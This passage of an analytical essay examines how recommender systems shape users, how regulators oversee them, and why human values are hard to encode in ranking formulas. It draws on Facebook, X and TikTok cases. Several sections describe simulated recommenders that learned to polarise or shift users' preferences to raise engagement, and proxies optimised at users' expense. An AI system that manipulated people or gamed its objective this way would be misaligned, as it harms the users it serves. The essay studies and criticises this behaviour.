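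Krueger and colleagues saw a related effect in a simulated news service, where the outer process led to larger changes in who used the service and what interested them. A company that tests versions of a feed for a month and keeps the winner is running a similar process by hand. The researchers also tried moving the competing copies between groups of users, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had caused. A company could do the same in its trials, but this would make long-term effects, including good ones, harder to measure.

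In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated a service that recommended political items to users whose opinions could shift. The program was explicitly rewarded for total long-term engagement. Through trial and error, it learned to polarise users with early recommendations and then satisfy them more reliably with partisan material.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) were more hopeful about control. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they trained a model on past interactions to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then penalised changes that were too far from the shifts they had defined as safe. In their simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. However, someone has to decide which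 changes count as safe, because preferences can also change in harmless ways, such as when a person takes up chess after watching a few good videos.

In all three studies, the researchers simulated the users and wrote the rules by which their tastes changed. The results show that a learning system can find such a strategy if one exists, but not how easily a feed changes real people or how often a live system has found the strategy. The basic method is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards that may arrive later. It is in commercial use. Chen and colleagues (2019) reported live experiments on YouTube with a recommender trained this way. X's documentation, by contrast, describes a model that predicts individual actions.

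Experiments with real people have had mixed results. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned about 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on several issues. Those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the algorithm leading users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

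The experiment provides field evidence for part of the loop, since a ranking changed whom people followed and those accounts then influenced later feeds. But it found no significant effect on party identification or on hostility between parties, and it tested the system X used before its current model.

Other experiments found smaller effects or none. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election and detected no significant change in polarisation. That design resembles the half of the X experiment that found little effect, because most of the users had already spent years with the algorithm. Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and slanted its recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The slant had limited effects on participants' policy opinions, although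 the exposure was short.

The evidence on what recommenders show people is stronger than the evidence on how they change people's preferences. *Regulating high-reach AI* (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which 14 of 23 studies found that YouTube's recommender could lead users towards problematic content. None of the experiments above tested whether a recommender had learned to change people's tastes because doing so raised engagement. To test that, a company would have to compare systems with short and long horizons and track the same people's preferences for months, preferably with questions whose answers the recommender never receives.

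### Complexity as an excuse

Some writers think that talk of complexity mostly benefits the companies. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan outlines these systems for general readers and finds that the main platforms share a basic logic of predicting and maximising engagement. The models may be intricate and their details secret, but the choice to aim for engagement is simple and publicly known.

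de Seta and Friedman (2025), in *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules*, go further. They quote the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, who said it was "very, very hard to tell what an algorithm is going to do". They regard such remarks as a smokescreen behind which companies collect data and profits. In their view, people make the rules and companies know very well what effects to expect. They also see a cost to public debate when nobody can distinguish a rule meant to keep people watching cat videos from one meant to suppress speech.

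Their main example is Facebook's reaction buttons. After Facebook added "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the "like" button, it gave the new reactions more weight in ranking. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* that each was at first worth five likes. Facebook's own researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and other low-quality material. The company reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not decline.

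The Facebook case supports the critics on the most important point, because people chose the weight, others warned them about it, and changing it improved the feed even though nobody could interpret the underlying model. The case gives less support to the claim that companies know the effects in advance. Facebook needed research to find out what effect the weight had, and it apparently did not expect that removing it would hurt the company so little.

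Complexity can excuse a company for failing to foresee a particular result, at least the first time, but it is a poor excuse for keeping a ranking weight after the company's own staff have measured the harm, or for not measuring it at all. Facebook took about three years to cut the weight of the angry reaction from five to zero, more because of its priorities than because of any technical difficulty.

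### What outsiders can establish without the code

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, regulators can examine the risks a large platform creates without understanding every detail of its systems, somewhat as a safety agency can crash-test a car without checking every engineering drawing. The law's strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including those from the design of their recommenders, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish reports on the results. The European Commission can demand internal documents and explanations of how an algorithm works, and approved researchers can apply for data.

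Söderlund and colleagues explain that such access matters because individual users each see only one feed and cannot see large-scale effects. A regulator with data on millions of accounts can compare teenagers with adults, or measure what happened after a company changed a setting. It can also read the company's own experiments and ask why managers ignored them.

The Commission's case against TikTok shows how far this approach can go without depending on the 2 billion lines of code. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night. Officials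 based the finding on TikTok's risk reports, internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts. They suggested changing the recommender and introducing effective screen-time breaks.

The preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer, and it came two years after the Commission opened the case. A company can replace its ranking model before a regulator decides about the old one. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and was still investigating its recommender in January 2026, when it widened the case to cover the risks of X's move to a recommender based on Grok.

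Access to evidence is also a weakness. Platforms write their own risk assessments and choose and pay their auditors. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. An audit may also confirm that a company followed its risk-assessment procedure without establishing that the feed is safe.

An audit of this kind would also not settle Newman's worry about covert influence. Statistics from many accounts might show that videos on one subject were spreading unusually far, but not whether an employee, an advertiser or a government had arranged it. To find that out, investigators need records of manual boosts and who made them.

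### Which kinds of control each premise defeats

People cannot approve every output on a large service because there are too many decisions. This is true however simple the system is, even for a feed that only shows posts in chronological order.

A large recommender system has too much code for anyone to predict its behaviour by reading all of it. Its size does little to reduce people's control over its aims and limits when the important settings are few and easy to find. Size also makes hidden faults harder to detect, but inspectors can concentrate on updates and test the running program.

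Entanglement and learned preferences are a bigger obstacle to prediction. Entanglement prevents engineers from reliably deducing how changing one input will affect the rest, and because the preferences are learned, nobody can look up why one post scored higher than another. People can still control the system by setting its aims, provided that they test each change and are willing to reverse it. Detection also remains possible, but it depends on experiments and good data, and a bias that nobody thinks to test for may last for years.

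Feedback loops prevent reliable long-term prediction, and they are the only one of the four that also threatens control over aims. If a company aims for viewing time and the system increases it by changing what people want, the setting has worked as designed, but the result may be one that nobody would have chosen. Correction is also incomplete because turning off the system doesn't undo its effects on people. In the X experiment, researchers could switch off the algorithm immediately, but people still followed the accounts it had led them to.

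## What it means to re-humanise technology

People who call for re-humanising technology agree that something human is missing, but they propose different remedies. Some researchers want to make visible the people who already build algorithmic systems, label data for them, moderate their content and adapt to them. Others want to redesign those systems around human values and rights. A third group wants people to take back decisions that software now makes.

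| Meaning of "re-humanise" | What it asks of a recommender | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Make people visible | Show who sets the weights, labels the data and moderates the posts | Outsiders can find out who made a decision and under what conditions |
| Design for human values | Change what the ranking aims for and who controls the user's profile | Users are freer or better off, even if no editor sees the feed |
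| Return decisions to people | Give editors or reviewers the last word on some items | Their judgement changes the results, and for the better |

A recommender could pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a feed could respect its users' wishes without having editors, and a newspaper can treat its readers badly even if editors choose every story.

### The people already in the system

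Minna Ruckenstein, a social scientist at the University of Helsinki, wants to make visible the people who promote algorithms, build them and put them to use. She thinks neither optimists nor pessimists look closely at these people, because both treat the technology as something that arrives by itself. Optimists marvel at machines that win at Go or diagnose rare diseases, while pessimists fear that algorithms will take away our free will.

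Much of the human work behind these systems then goes unnoticed. Workers gather, clean and label the data a model learns from, designers and marketers shape the product, and users spend hours adjusting to it. Ruckenstein concludes that "autonomous" is the wrong word for such systems. She challenges the idea that machines could or should ever work autonomously, and she avoids the term "artificial intelligence" because it suggests a power that runs without people. She advises giving up inflated promises, installing systems that do what their makers claim, and supporting people's ability to act alongside them. She doesn't idealise the people involved, and counts accomplices among them as well as innovators and sceptics.

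Other researchers share this starting point. Malmö University's *Re-humanising Automated Decision-Making* describes a research network, active from 2019 to 2023, whose members held that humans take part in every stage of automated decisions. The members asked how design could improve by "accounting for the presence of people, rather than assuming their absence", according to Monash University's *Re-humanising automated decision making*. Ruckenstein also co-hosted a workshop on the idea. ADM Nordic's *Re-humanising automated decision-making* describes one of the workshop's cases, which concerned software that supports municipal caseworkers.

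Outsourced moderators, such as those in Wagner's Facebook case, are the clearest example of hidden workers on social media. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) explains that the posts left for them are often the most complex and distressing. Viewers see a feed without the worst videos and learn nothing about the moderators who had to watch them.

Whether Ruckenstein is right about autonomy depends on the timescale. Over several months, X's feed is the work of people. But nobody intervenes between a user opening the app and the posts appearing, so "autonomous" fairly describes that step. Her claim that machines *should* never work autonomously needs a separate argument, because a system's current dependence on hidden workers doesn't show that a company would be wrong to automate their jobs.

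The argument works better as a point about responsibility, where it supports de Seta and Friedman's complaint that companies hide behind their algorithms. X's published weights are useful here, but they don't show who raised a penalty or why. To make the people behind its algorithm visible, X would also have to publish a record of those decisions.

### Digital humanism

Digital humanism, a movement begun in 2019, holds that human rights, democracy and inclusion should guide the design of technology. Prem, Neidhardt and colleagues (2023) apply its principles to recommenders in *Digital Humanism and Norms in Recommender Systems*. They reject the idea that technology's course is inevitable and society must adjust to it, and they are as interested in power as in ethics. A recommender's owner learns more about a user with every recommendation, while the user often does not know what the owner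 is trying to achieve. The owner can use that knowledge to influence the user further, so the imbalance tends to grow.

Prem and colleagues want services to tell users what the ranking optimises, and to let them understand and change the preferences the system has inferred. They also propose "unbundling", which separates personalisation from the service that supplies the content. On an unbundled video site, one company would supply the videos, and software of the user's choice would store the viewing history and rank the videos. Users could take their profile with them to another site.

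Some of their proposals go beyond the individual user. They want research into democratic control of recommendations, and they regard the EU's rule that very large platforms must offer an option without profiling as a first step. They would also like a flight recommender to consider environmental effects, and perhaps suggest attending a conference online. (They admit that this is well beyond the current market. A company that sells flights has an obvious reason not to offer it.)

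Society may also decide to forbid some recommenders. Prem and colleagues give the example of software that advises carers to stop caring for an elderly person based on the person's predicted life expectancy. Few people would object to forbidding this, but Prem and colleagues also state that recommendations affecting other people's livelihood are in general incompatible with human dignity. Taken literally, this would rule out job sites and most music services, since a musician's income depends partly on who hears the songs. They presumably mean something narrower, because they also want recommenders to give suppliers more power.

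Prem and colleagues concede that principles such as fairness give designers little guidance, and that fairness may mean one thing for news and another for shopping. A company could claim that almost any feed respects human dignity. It would find it harder to make false claims about unbundling, because an inspector can check whether users can take their profiles elsewhere.

### The warning from MyData

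A Finnish movement called MyData had already tried to give people control of their data in much this way. MyData Global's *MyData in Motion* (2025) traces the movement's "human-centric" vision to a 2014 white paper developed with Finland's transport and communications ministry. The white paper proposed replacing a system centred on organisations with one centred on the individual. Its diagram places a person in the middle, and data pass from one service to another only through that person or with their permission.

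*The social imaginaries of data activism* draws on Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein's work with the movement from 2014 to 2018. They sympathised with its aims but doubted that better data infrastructure would achieve them. To explain why, they use the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea of "reverse adaptation", in which people adapt to a technical system when the system should adapt to them. Winner thought such a system could take over its markets, influence the politicians meant to regulate it and create the needs it serves.

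MyData's supporters hoped to reverse this process, but Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein think the movement could extend it instead. A market in personal data encourages people to produce more data, and it assumes they can make informed choices about every use. Poorer people might have to trade their privacy for internet access or housing, and people with a disease might earn income from data about it. A deal that suits one person may also harm others. Speakers at the movement's 2016 conference talked of "the person as the platform" and "the API of me" (an API is the interface through which programs exchange data). These slogans were meant to put people first, but they describe a person as a component of a technical system.

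This is the basis of Ruckenstein's warning that "human-centric" technology can dehumanise people by expecting them to fit a process designed for machines. The warning rests on close observation and argument, and Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein did not measure the possible harms they describe. *Data agency at stake* (Lehtiniemi and Haapoja, 2020) adds some support, using material collected at an event that shaped the movement. Lehtiniemi and Haapoja found that working with companies encouraged activists to see participation as taking part in data markets, which could narrow their aims. Other participants framed participation in terms of rights.

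Suppose someone comes home from a funeral and doesn't want to see jokes in their feed that evening. The nearest available control is probably "not interested", which the system may treat as a lasting dislike of comedy. The user has to express a passing mood through one of the few signals the system accepts, then undo the effect later. Fifty sliders would be more precise but would take more work to use. Digital humanists therefore need to consider the effort a new control requires as well as the power it gives users.

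Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein prefer collective arrangements, which would relieve individuals of some of this work. Members of a cooperative could own data together, or a community could agree to ban trade in certain kinds of data. At the 2017 conference, they helped run a series of sessions called "Our Data".

### Algorethics and its limits

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advised Pope Francis on AI, introduced the term "algorethics". The University of Notre Dame's *Algorethics* (2024), an announcement of one of his talks, defines it as the study of the ethical implications of technologies, especially AI, focusing on transparent algorithms and accountability for biased data. In practice, the term usually means building ethical principles into software from the start. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft and IBM signed in 2020, commits its signatories to principles such as transparency,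 inclusion and impartiality.

Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, argues that building ethical values into recommenders is necessary but can't be enough. Designers need definite values to build in, and cultures disagree about them. Software that tries to infer values from people's behaviour still depends on an objective that someone fixed in advance. There is also no standard test of whether a recommender is ethical. Above all, a company that earns its money from engagement is unlikely to install a safeguard that reduces it. Machidon points to internal TikTok documents, cited in legal briefs, according to which dealing with compulsive use was "not a priority for any other team".

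As remedies, he proposes laws that require safeguards, particularly for children, and research on how recommenders exploit psychological weaknesses. He also thinks schools should teach pupils about recommenders, much as many teach bicycle safety.

Machidon is most persuasive about incentives, since an ethical ranking rule does nothing on a service that won't adopt it. Facebook was slow to reduce the weight it gave angry reactions, which supports his point. But his remedies bring back some of the difficulties he finds in algorethics. A law requiring an ethical recommender needs a test that inspectors can apply, so someone must still choose what to measure. He also suggests detecting vulnerable users, such as minors, to protect them, which would require much of the profiling he objects to. He calls education the most effective way to build resilience against manipulation but doesn't compare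 it with other measures.

Benanti would probably accept much of the criticism. He has said that an engineering ethics based on meeting standards is not enough, because a well-designed weapon is still dangerous and good brakes don't help a driver decide where to go. Machidon's objection therefore applies mainly to the narrow, technical version of algorethics.

### Whether recommenders reduce people to behaviour

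Machidon also has a deeper complaint, that recommenders inherently reduce human beings to quantities. In his description, the user becomes a function that takes behavioural data, x, and returns a recommendation, y. As a description of the calculation, this is close to the truth. If h is everything the system has recorded about a user and p is a post, the ranking score is

score = f(h, p)

Two users with the same h get the same score for every post, however different they are in ways the system hasn't recorded. Someone looking for help with depression and someone drawn to despair might watch the same ten videos, and the system would then treat them alike. Machidon cites an Amnesty International investigation of TikTok, which found that users who showed an interest in mental health were soon getting videos that romanticised self-harm.

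However, everyone who selects things for other people works from partial information. A newspaper editor gives every reader the same front page, which in one sense reduces them more than a personalised feed does, because it ignores their differences. If the complaint is specifically about behavioural data, the word "inherently" is also too strong, because some recommenders use preferences that people state when they sign up, or expert knowledge about the items. These are data too, but if using any data about a person counts as reducing them, the complaint doesn't help us tell good recommenders from bad ones, because it applies equally to both.

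The more important questions are which facts are missing, whether users can supply them, and what the company does with the facts it has. For the depressed user, the problem is that nothing in h indicates what the videos were for, and a ranking based on engagement may not need that information. Asking "Did this help?" would still produce a number, but a better one for that user.

Machidon also worries that people gradually start to resemble their profiles. He draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's warning about "moral deskilling", a loss of judgement through lack of practice. This would be a much worse kind of reduction, because it would change the person as well as the description. But experiments on whether feeds change people's preferences have had mixed results, so this is not yet an established effect of recommenders in general.

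### Handing decisions back

For many people, re-humanising technology means putting a person back in charge. The ADM+S Centre's *Humans, Machines, and Decision Responsibility* describes the hope that human control might "defend human values from mindless technocracy", and notes that regulators often act on this hope by prescribing a "human in the loop". On a feed, editors might choose the pool of items that software ranks, or a reviewer might hear appeals from people whose posts the software removed. The reviewer's presence alone is little evidence of human control, because a person without time or authority can end up in what Wagner calls quasi-automation.

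### Objections

Sceptics can point out that human gatekeepers were biased and unaccountable too. One example is Facebook's removal of Nick Ut's famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. *Custodians of the Internet* recounts that a paid human reviewer almost certainly took down the post, although software or another user may have flagged it. The reviewer was following Facebook's rules, because trainers had used this photograph to show staff what to remove. Traditional media had also debated the picture.

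Being able to ask a human being for reasons is little advantage in this case, because the reviewer had not written the policy and those who wrote it may never have seen the post. The example is strong evidence against the idea that human decisions are automatically humane, and it supports making people visible, provided that this includes the people who write the policies.

The slogan also leaves unclear whose humanity is at stake. Viewers benefit when a feed contains no torture videos, but a moderator may have had to watch them first. MyData's diagram centres on an individual with data to manage, while Prem and colleagues also care about suppliers, whose interests can conflict with those of the audience. Digital humanists can answer that human rights set a minimum and that democratic debate should settle the rest. This procedure is reasonable, but designers have to choose a ranking before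 the debate is over.

Making human work visible does not change any ranking by itself. If X published the name of every engineer and moderator, each post would keep the same score. Visibility has to work indirectly, by giving critics someone to question and workers a stronger case for better conditions, and it can easily fail. In 2011 the University of Sydney decided to clear space in its Fisher Library, and the librarian, John Shipp, devised a "dust test" to remove books that nobody had borrowed for five years. Students knew who had made the rule and how it worked. Krook (2025) describes in *Building Serendipity into Recommender Algorithms on Online Platforms* how they organised a mass borrowing to save the books, without success. More than 500,000 volumes, nearly half the collection, went into storage.

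The dust test also gives us reason to distrust fond memories of older media. Shipp was a human curator, yet he sorted books by past use, much as a recommender sorts posts by engagement. Krook tells the story to show what people lose when popularity determines what they can find by chance, and he thinks the same loss has happened online since the days of home-made GeoCities pages and chronological forums. He grants that some of the nostalgia for the early internet may be overstated.

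People can remember the past too kindly and still be right to value the pleasure of finding what they weren't looking for. Software could provide some of this by picking a few items at random, so the pleasure doesn't depend on human selection. It may not depend on human control either. Krook retells the writer Anne Helen Petersen's memory of wandering round a college campus in the early 2000s in search of a friend, with no phone and no idea how the night would turn out. Petersen misses having "so much less control".

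## Why human values are hard to turn into ranking criteria

A value-based criterion ranks items by something people say they care about, such as accuracy or diversity, and not by predicted engagement alone. Because a ranking score is a number, someone has to decide which values count, find a measurable proxy for each, and weigh the values against each other. People disagree about these decisions, and many act against their stated wishes.

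### What people do, what they say and what they would endorse

Economists infer revealed preferences from what people do and learn stated preferences by asking them. The two can differ, as when someone says they want serious news and then watches an hour of celebrity gossip. After careful thought, the person may endorse something different from both, since people often answer questions hastily or try to make a good impression.

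Recommenders mostly learn from behaviour because there is so much of it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. The same behaviour can also mean different things in different people. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* points out that if older users read more slowly, a system that treats reading time as satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are.

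Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality content but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, rates as unreliable. When they were then asked to build a news feed for an imaginary person, they favoured accuracy and diversity but kept room for posts the person would find entertaining or relevant. They found the feeds they built more satisfying and higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement.

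The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded four people for not having one. They asked participants to choose for an imaginary reader to reduce the pressure to look good, but people may choose more high-mindedly for someone else than for themselves at the end of a long day.

Asking users directly has its own problems. *Compass* (2026) notes that people find it hard to communicate their preferences accurately, even when they can write them in ordinary language. Surveys reach few users, and small changes in wording can change the answers. Companies often train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, but these predictions are another proxy, and someone has to keep checking them against real answers.

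Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, suggest getting closer to what people would endorse by showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and asking them, after some reflection, how well these matched their goals. The answer would probably be more considered than a click, but it would give engineers little idea which of several thousand posts had caused a poor match.

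### When longer sessions make users worse off

Even a company that only wanted to make its users happy could go wrong by relying on their behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have been glad of more.

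In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. An item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and the user then goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. The thoughtful self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants another with probability q. W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The averages are:

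net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items they watched after they'd had enough. The table uses invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1, so each wanted item brings a net gain of 1 and each unwanted one a loss of 1.

| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
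|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Content that interests the user for longer | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish content (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Still more moreish (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish (p = 0.95) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 can't tell from this alone whether users are better or worse off. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions lengthen until the user gains almost nothing from them. At p = 0.95, a visit would bring 10 wanted items and 19 unwanted ones, so the thoughtful self stops opening the app. The company sees steady growth and then suddenly loses a heavy user, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey".

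They also prove that engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. To test whether this holds, a company could ask people after each session how satisfied they were. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The company could also insert a break and count how many people leave, since those who leave at the first interruption may have been staying on impulse.

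The model shows how a well-meaning company could harm its users, but it doesn't measure how strongly any real feed makes people want to keep scrolling. It also assumes that what people want on reflection is what they really want. This is reasonable when someone regrets an hour of scrolling, but less so when a football fan vaguely feels they ought to be reading about pension reform instead.

Users can try to correct the system by changing their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses the same idea of two selves to work out what this takes. Suppose a tempting video holds a user for 10 minutes on average, and one she values more holds her for 4. A system that maximises viewing time will recommend the valued video only if she opens the tempting one less than 40% of the time, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. She has to give up some enjoyment now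 to get better recommendations later, which is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. In the model, users who don't plan that far ahead end up following the system's aim. Even adding a button that takes a little effort to press can greatly reduce the foresight they need, because it lets them show that they aren't interested without leaving.

### What happens to values the formula omits

Even a company that knew exactly what its users valued could measure only part of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when a system optimises an incomplete list of values. They assume people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, such as users' attention, so beyond some point a system can increase one only by reducing another. The system's formula covers only some of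 the attributes, and the system optimises it as far as it can.

If such a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one, so it has not reached a final state.

In an invented example, a feed has 12 units of attention to divide among engagement, accuracy and well-being. The true value to users is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of any one adds less than the last. An equal split gives √4 + √4 + √4 = 6, the highest possible total. A system that optimises only engagement puts all 12 units there and gets √12 ≈ 3.46. One that optimises only engagement and accuracy gives 6 units to each and none to well-being, for a total of √6 + √6 ≈ 4.90.

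Adding accuracy to the formula is therefore a real improvement for a company that used to rank by engagement alone. But it does nothing for well-being, and a company that started with the equal split would make its users worse off by adopting the same formula. The harm can also come late, as it does when the feed begins with plenty of well-being and little of the other two:

| Engagement | Accuracy | Well-being | Score on the formula | True value |
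|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The score rises at every step, while the true value rises and then falls. A trial that covered only the first two steps would make the formula look excellent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their example of a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two attributes they put in the formula, the overall value eventually fell.

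They also give conditions under which any incomplete formula eventually makes people worse off without limit. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing any attribute too far leads to a state that is impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. In the table, the loss is limited because well-being stops at zero, but real well-being can fall below that, since a feed can leave someone feeling worse than if they had never opened it.

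### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything its formula omits. In the table, this would hold well-being at 8 and leave the true value at 5.66, which is safe but gives up the possible gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

Another remedy is to keep revising the formula. People choose the attributes that currently matter most to them relative to the resources needed to improve them, let the system improve those for a while, and then choose again. In the table, they would begin with engagement and accuracy, because those are scarce, and stop or change the formula at 4, 4 and 4, when all three matter equally. This works if the system reduces omitted attributes only when doing so improves the ones in the formula, and if it works slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two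 remedies can, in theory, reach the best possible state.

But people can stop at the right moment only if they can see well-being falling, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure. Regularly revising a real feed's ranking formula therefore requires surveys or studies of the outcomes the formula leaves out.

The bleak result also depends on assumptions that don't always hold. A badly tuned feed may have room to improve in several ways at once, as Facebook's did when it rewarded angry reactions. An omitted value may rise along with a measured one, or a filter may keep it from falling too far. No real recommender optimises without limit, because it can only choose among posts that people have written and its engineers can stop adjusting it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that pursuing even a very simple proxy can improve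 on the present state if the system is weak enough.

Adding every value to the formula doesn't fully solve the problem either. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when maximising a proxy is harmful. Partly in response to his work, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied formulas that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Suppose the feed with 12 units of attention uses this formula:

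score = 1.01 × engagement + accuracy + well-being

The weights are almost equal, yet putting everything into engagement gives the highest score, 12.12, while the true value is again only 3.46. The formula goes wrong because a twelfth unit of engagement adds as much to the score as the first, whereas each extra unit is worth less to users. Designers can build in diminishing returns, as X does when it lowers the score of an author's second and third posts, but they have to choose how fast the returns diminish.

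Cross and colleagues show that such a formula can exist whenever one of the system's efficient options is bad for people. An option is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. They don't show how likely designers are to end up with such a formula. They suggest that systems choose among the better options instead of always taking the top-scoring one, which would limit the damage from a wrong weight.

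### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook tried to build a human value into its ranking. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. He said research had linked passively watching videos to lower well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on the site.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of the Wall Street Journal found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new goal served both purposes, which made it easy to adopt and harder to question.

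Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to an internal document that the American broadcaster KEYT reported on. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and Facebook used the results to adjust its weights. But asking people which feedback they find meaningful doesn't measure how a quarrel affects the people who have to read it.

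The company's point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before these adjustments, a significant comment received 30 points whether it consoled someone or insulted them.

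Comments are at best a means to closer relationships. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a simple model to show why rewarding a means is risky. An agent must pass through an intermediate step to reach its real goal, then wait a long time before it can try again. If it gets even a small reward for being at the intermediate step, it can earn the most reward by staying there. Similarly, a feed that earns points for every comment can score well by keeping an argument going.

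Facebook got some of the results it had hoped for. Time on the site fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were spreading furthest. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a separate 2019 report that found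 the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns.

This evidence has weaknesses. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and wanted the ranking changed, and the Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The documents show convincingly that staff saw harmful incentives, but they don't show how much of the public's anger the ranking caused.

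The corrections took years. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts reshared beyond the original author's friends and followers. Staff then focused on a part of the formula that promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. By that September, reactions earned between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

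Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure that staff had found faulty. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

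James Barnes, a former employee, said that Facebook had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. The company failed to predict the effects, but it had not lost control of its system altogether. Within months, it had evidence that something was wrong. Its staff later identified a setting that contributed to the problem, and changing it had the intended effect. The correction was slow, and much of the delay after April 2020 came from management's reluctance to lose engagement.

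People outside the company had far less control. Publishers and parties could only adapt to the new incentives, and users could complain in surveys. Facebook also could not fully reverse the effects by changing a weight, because a party that has learned to attack its opponents may keep doing so.

### Who chooses the values

When Zuckerberg weighed false content against engagement, he made a value judgement for nearly three billion users. Another executive might have decided more wisely, but would have had no more right to decide for everyone.

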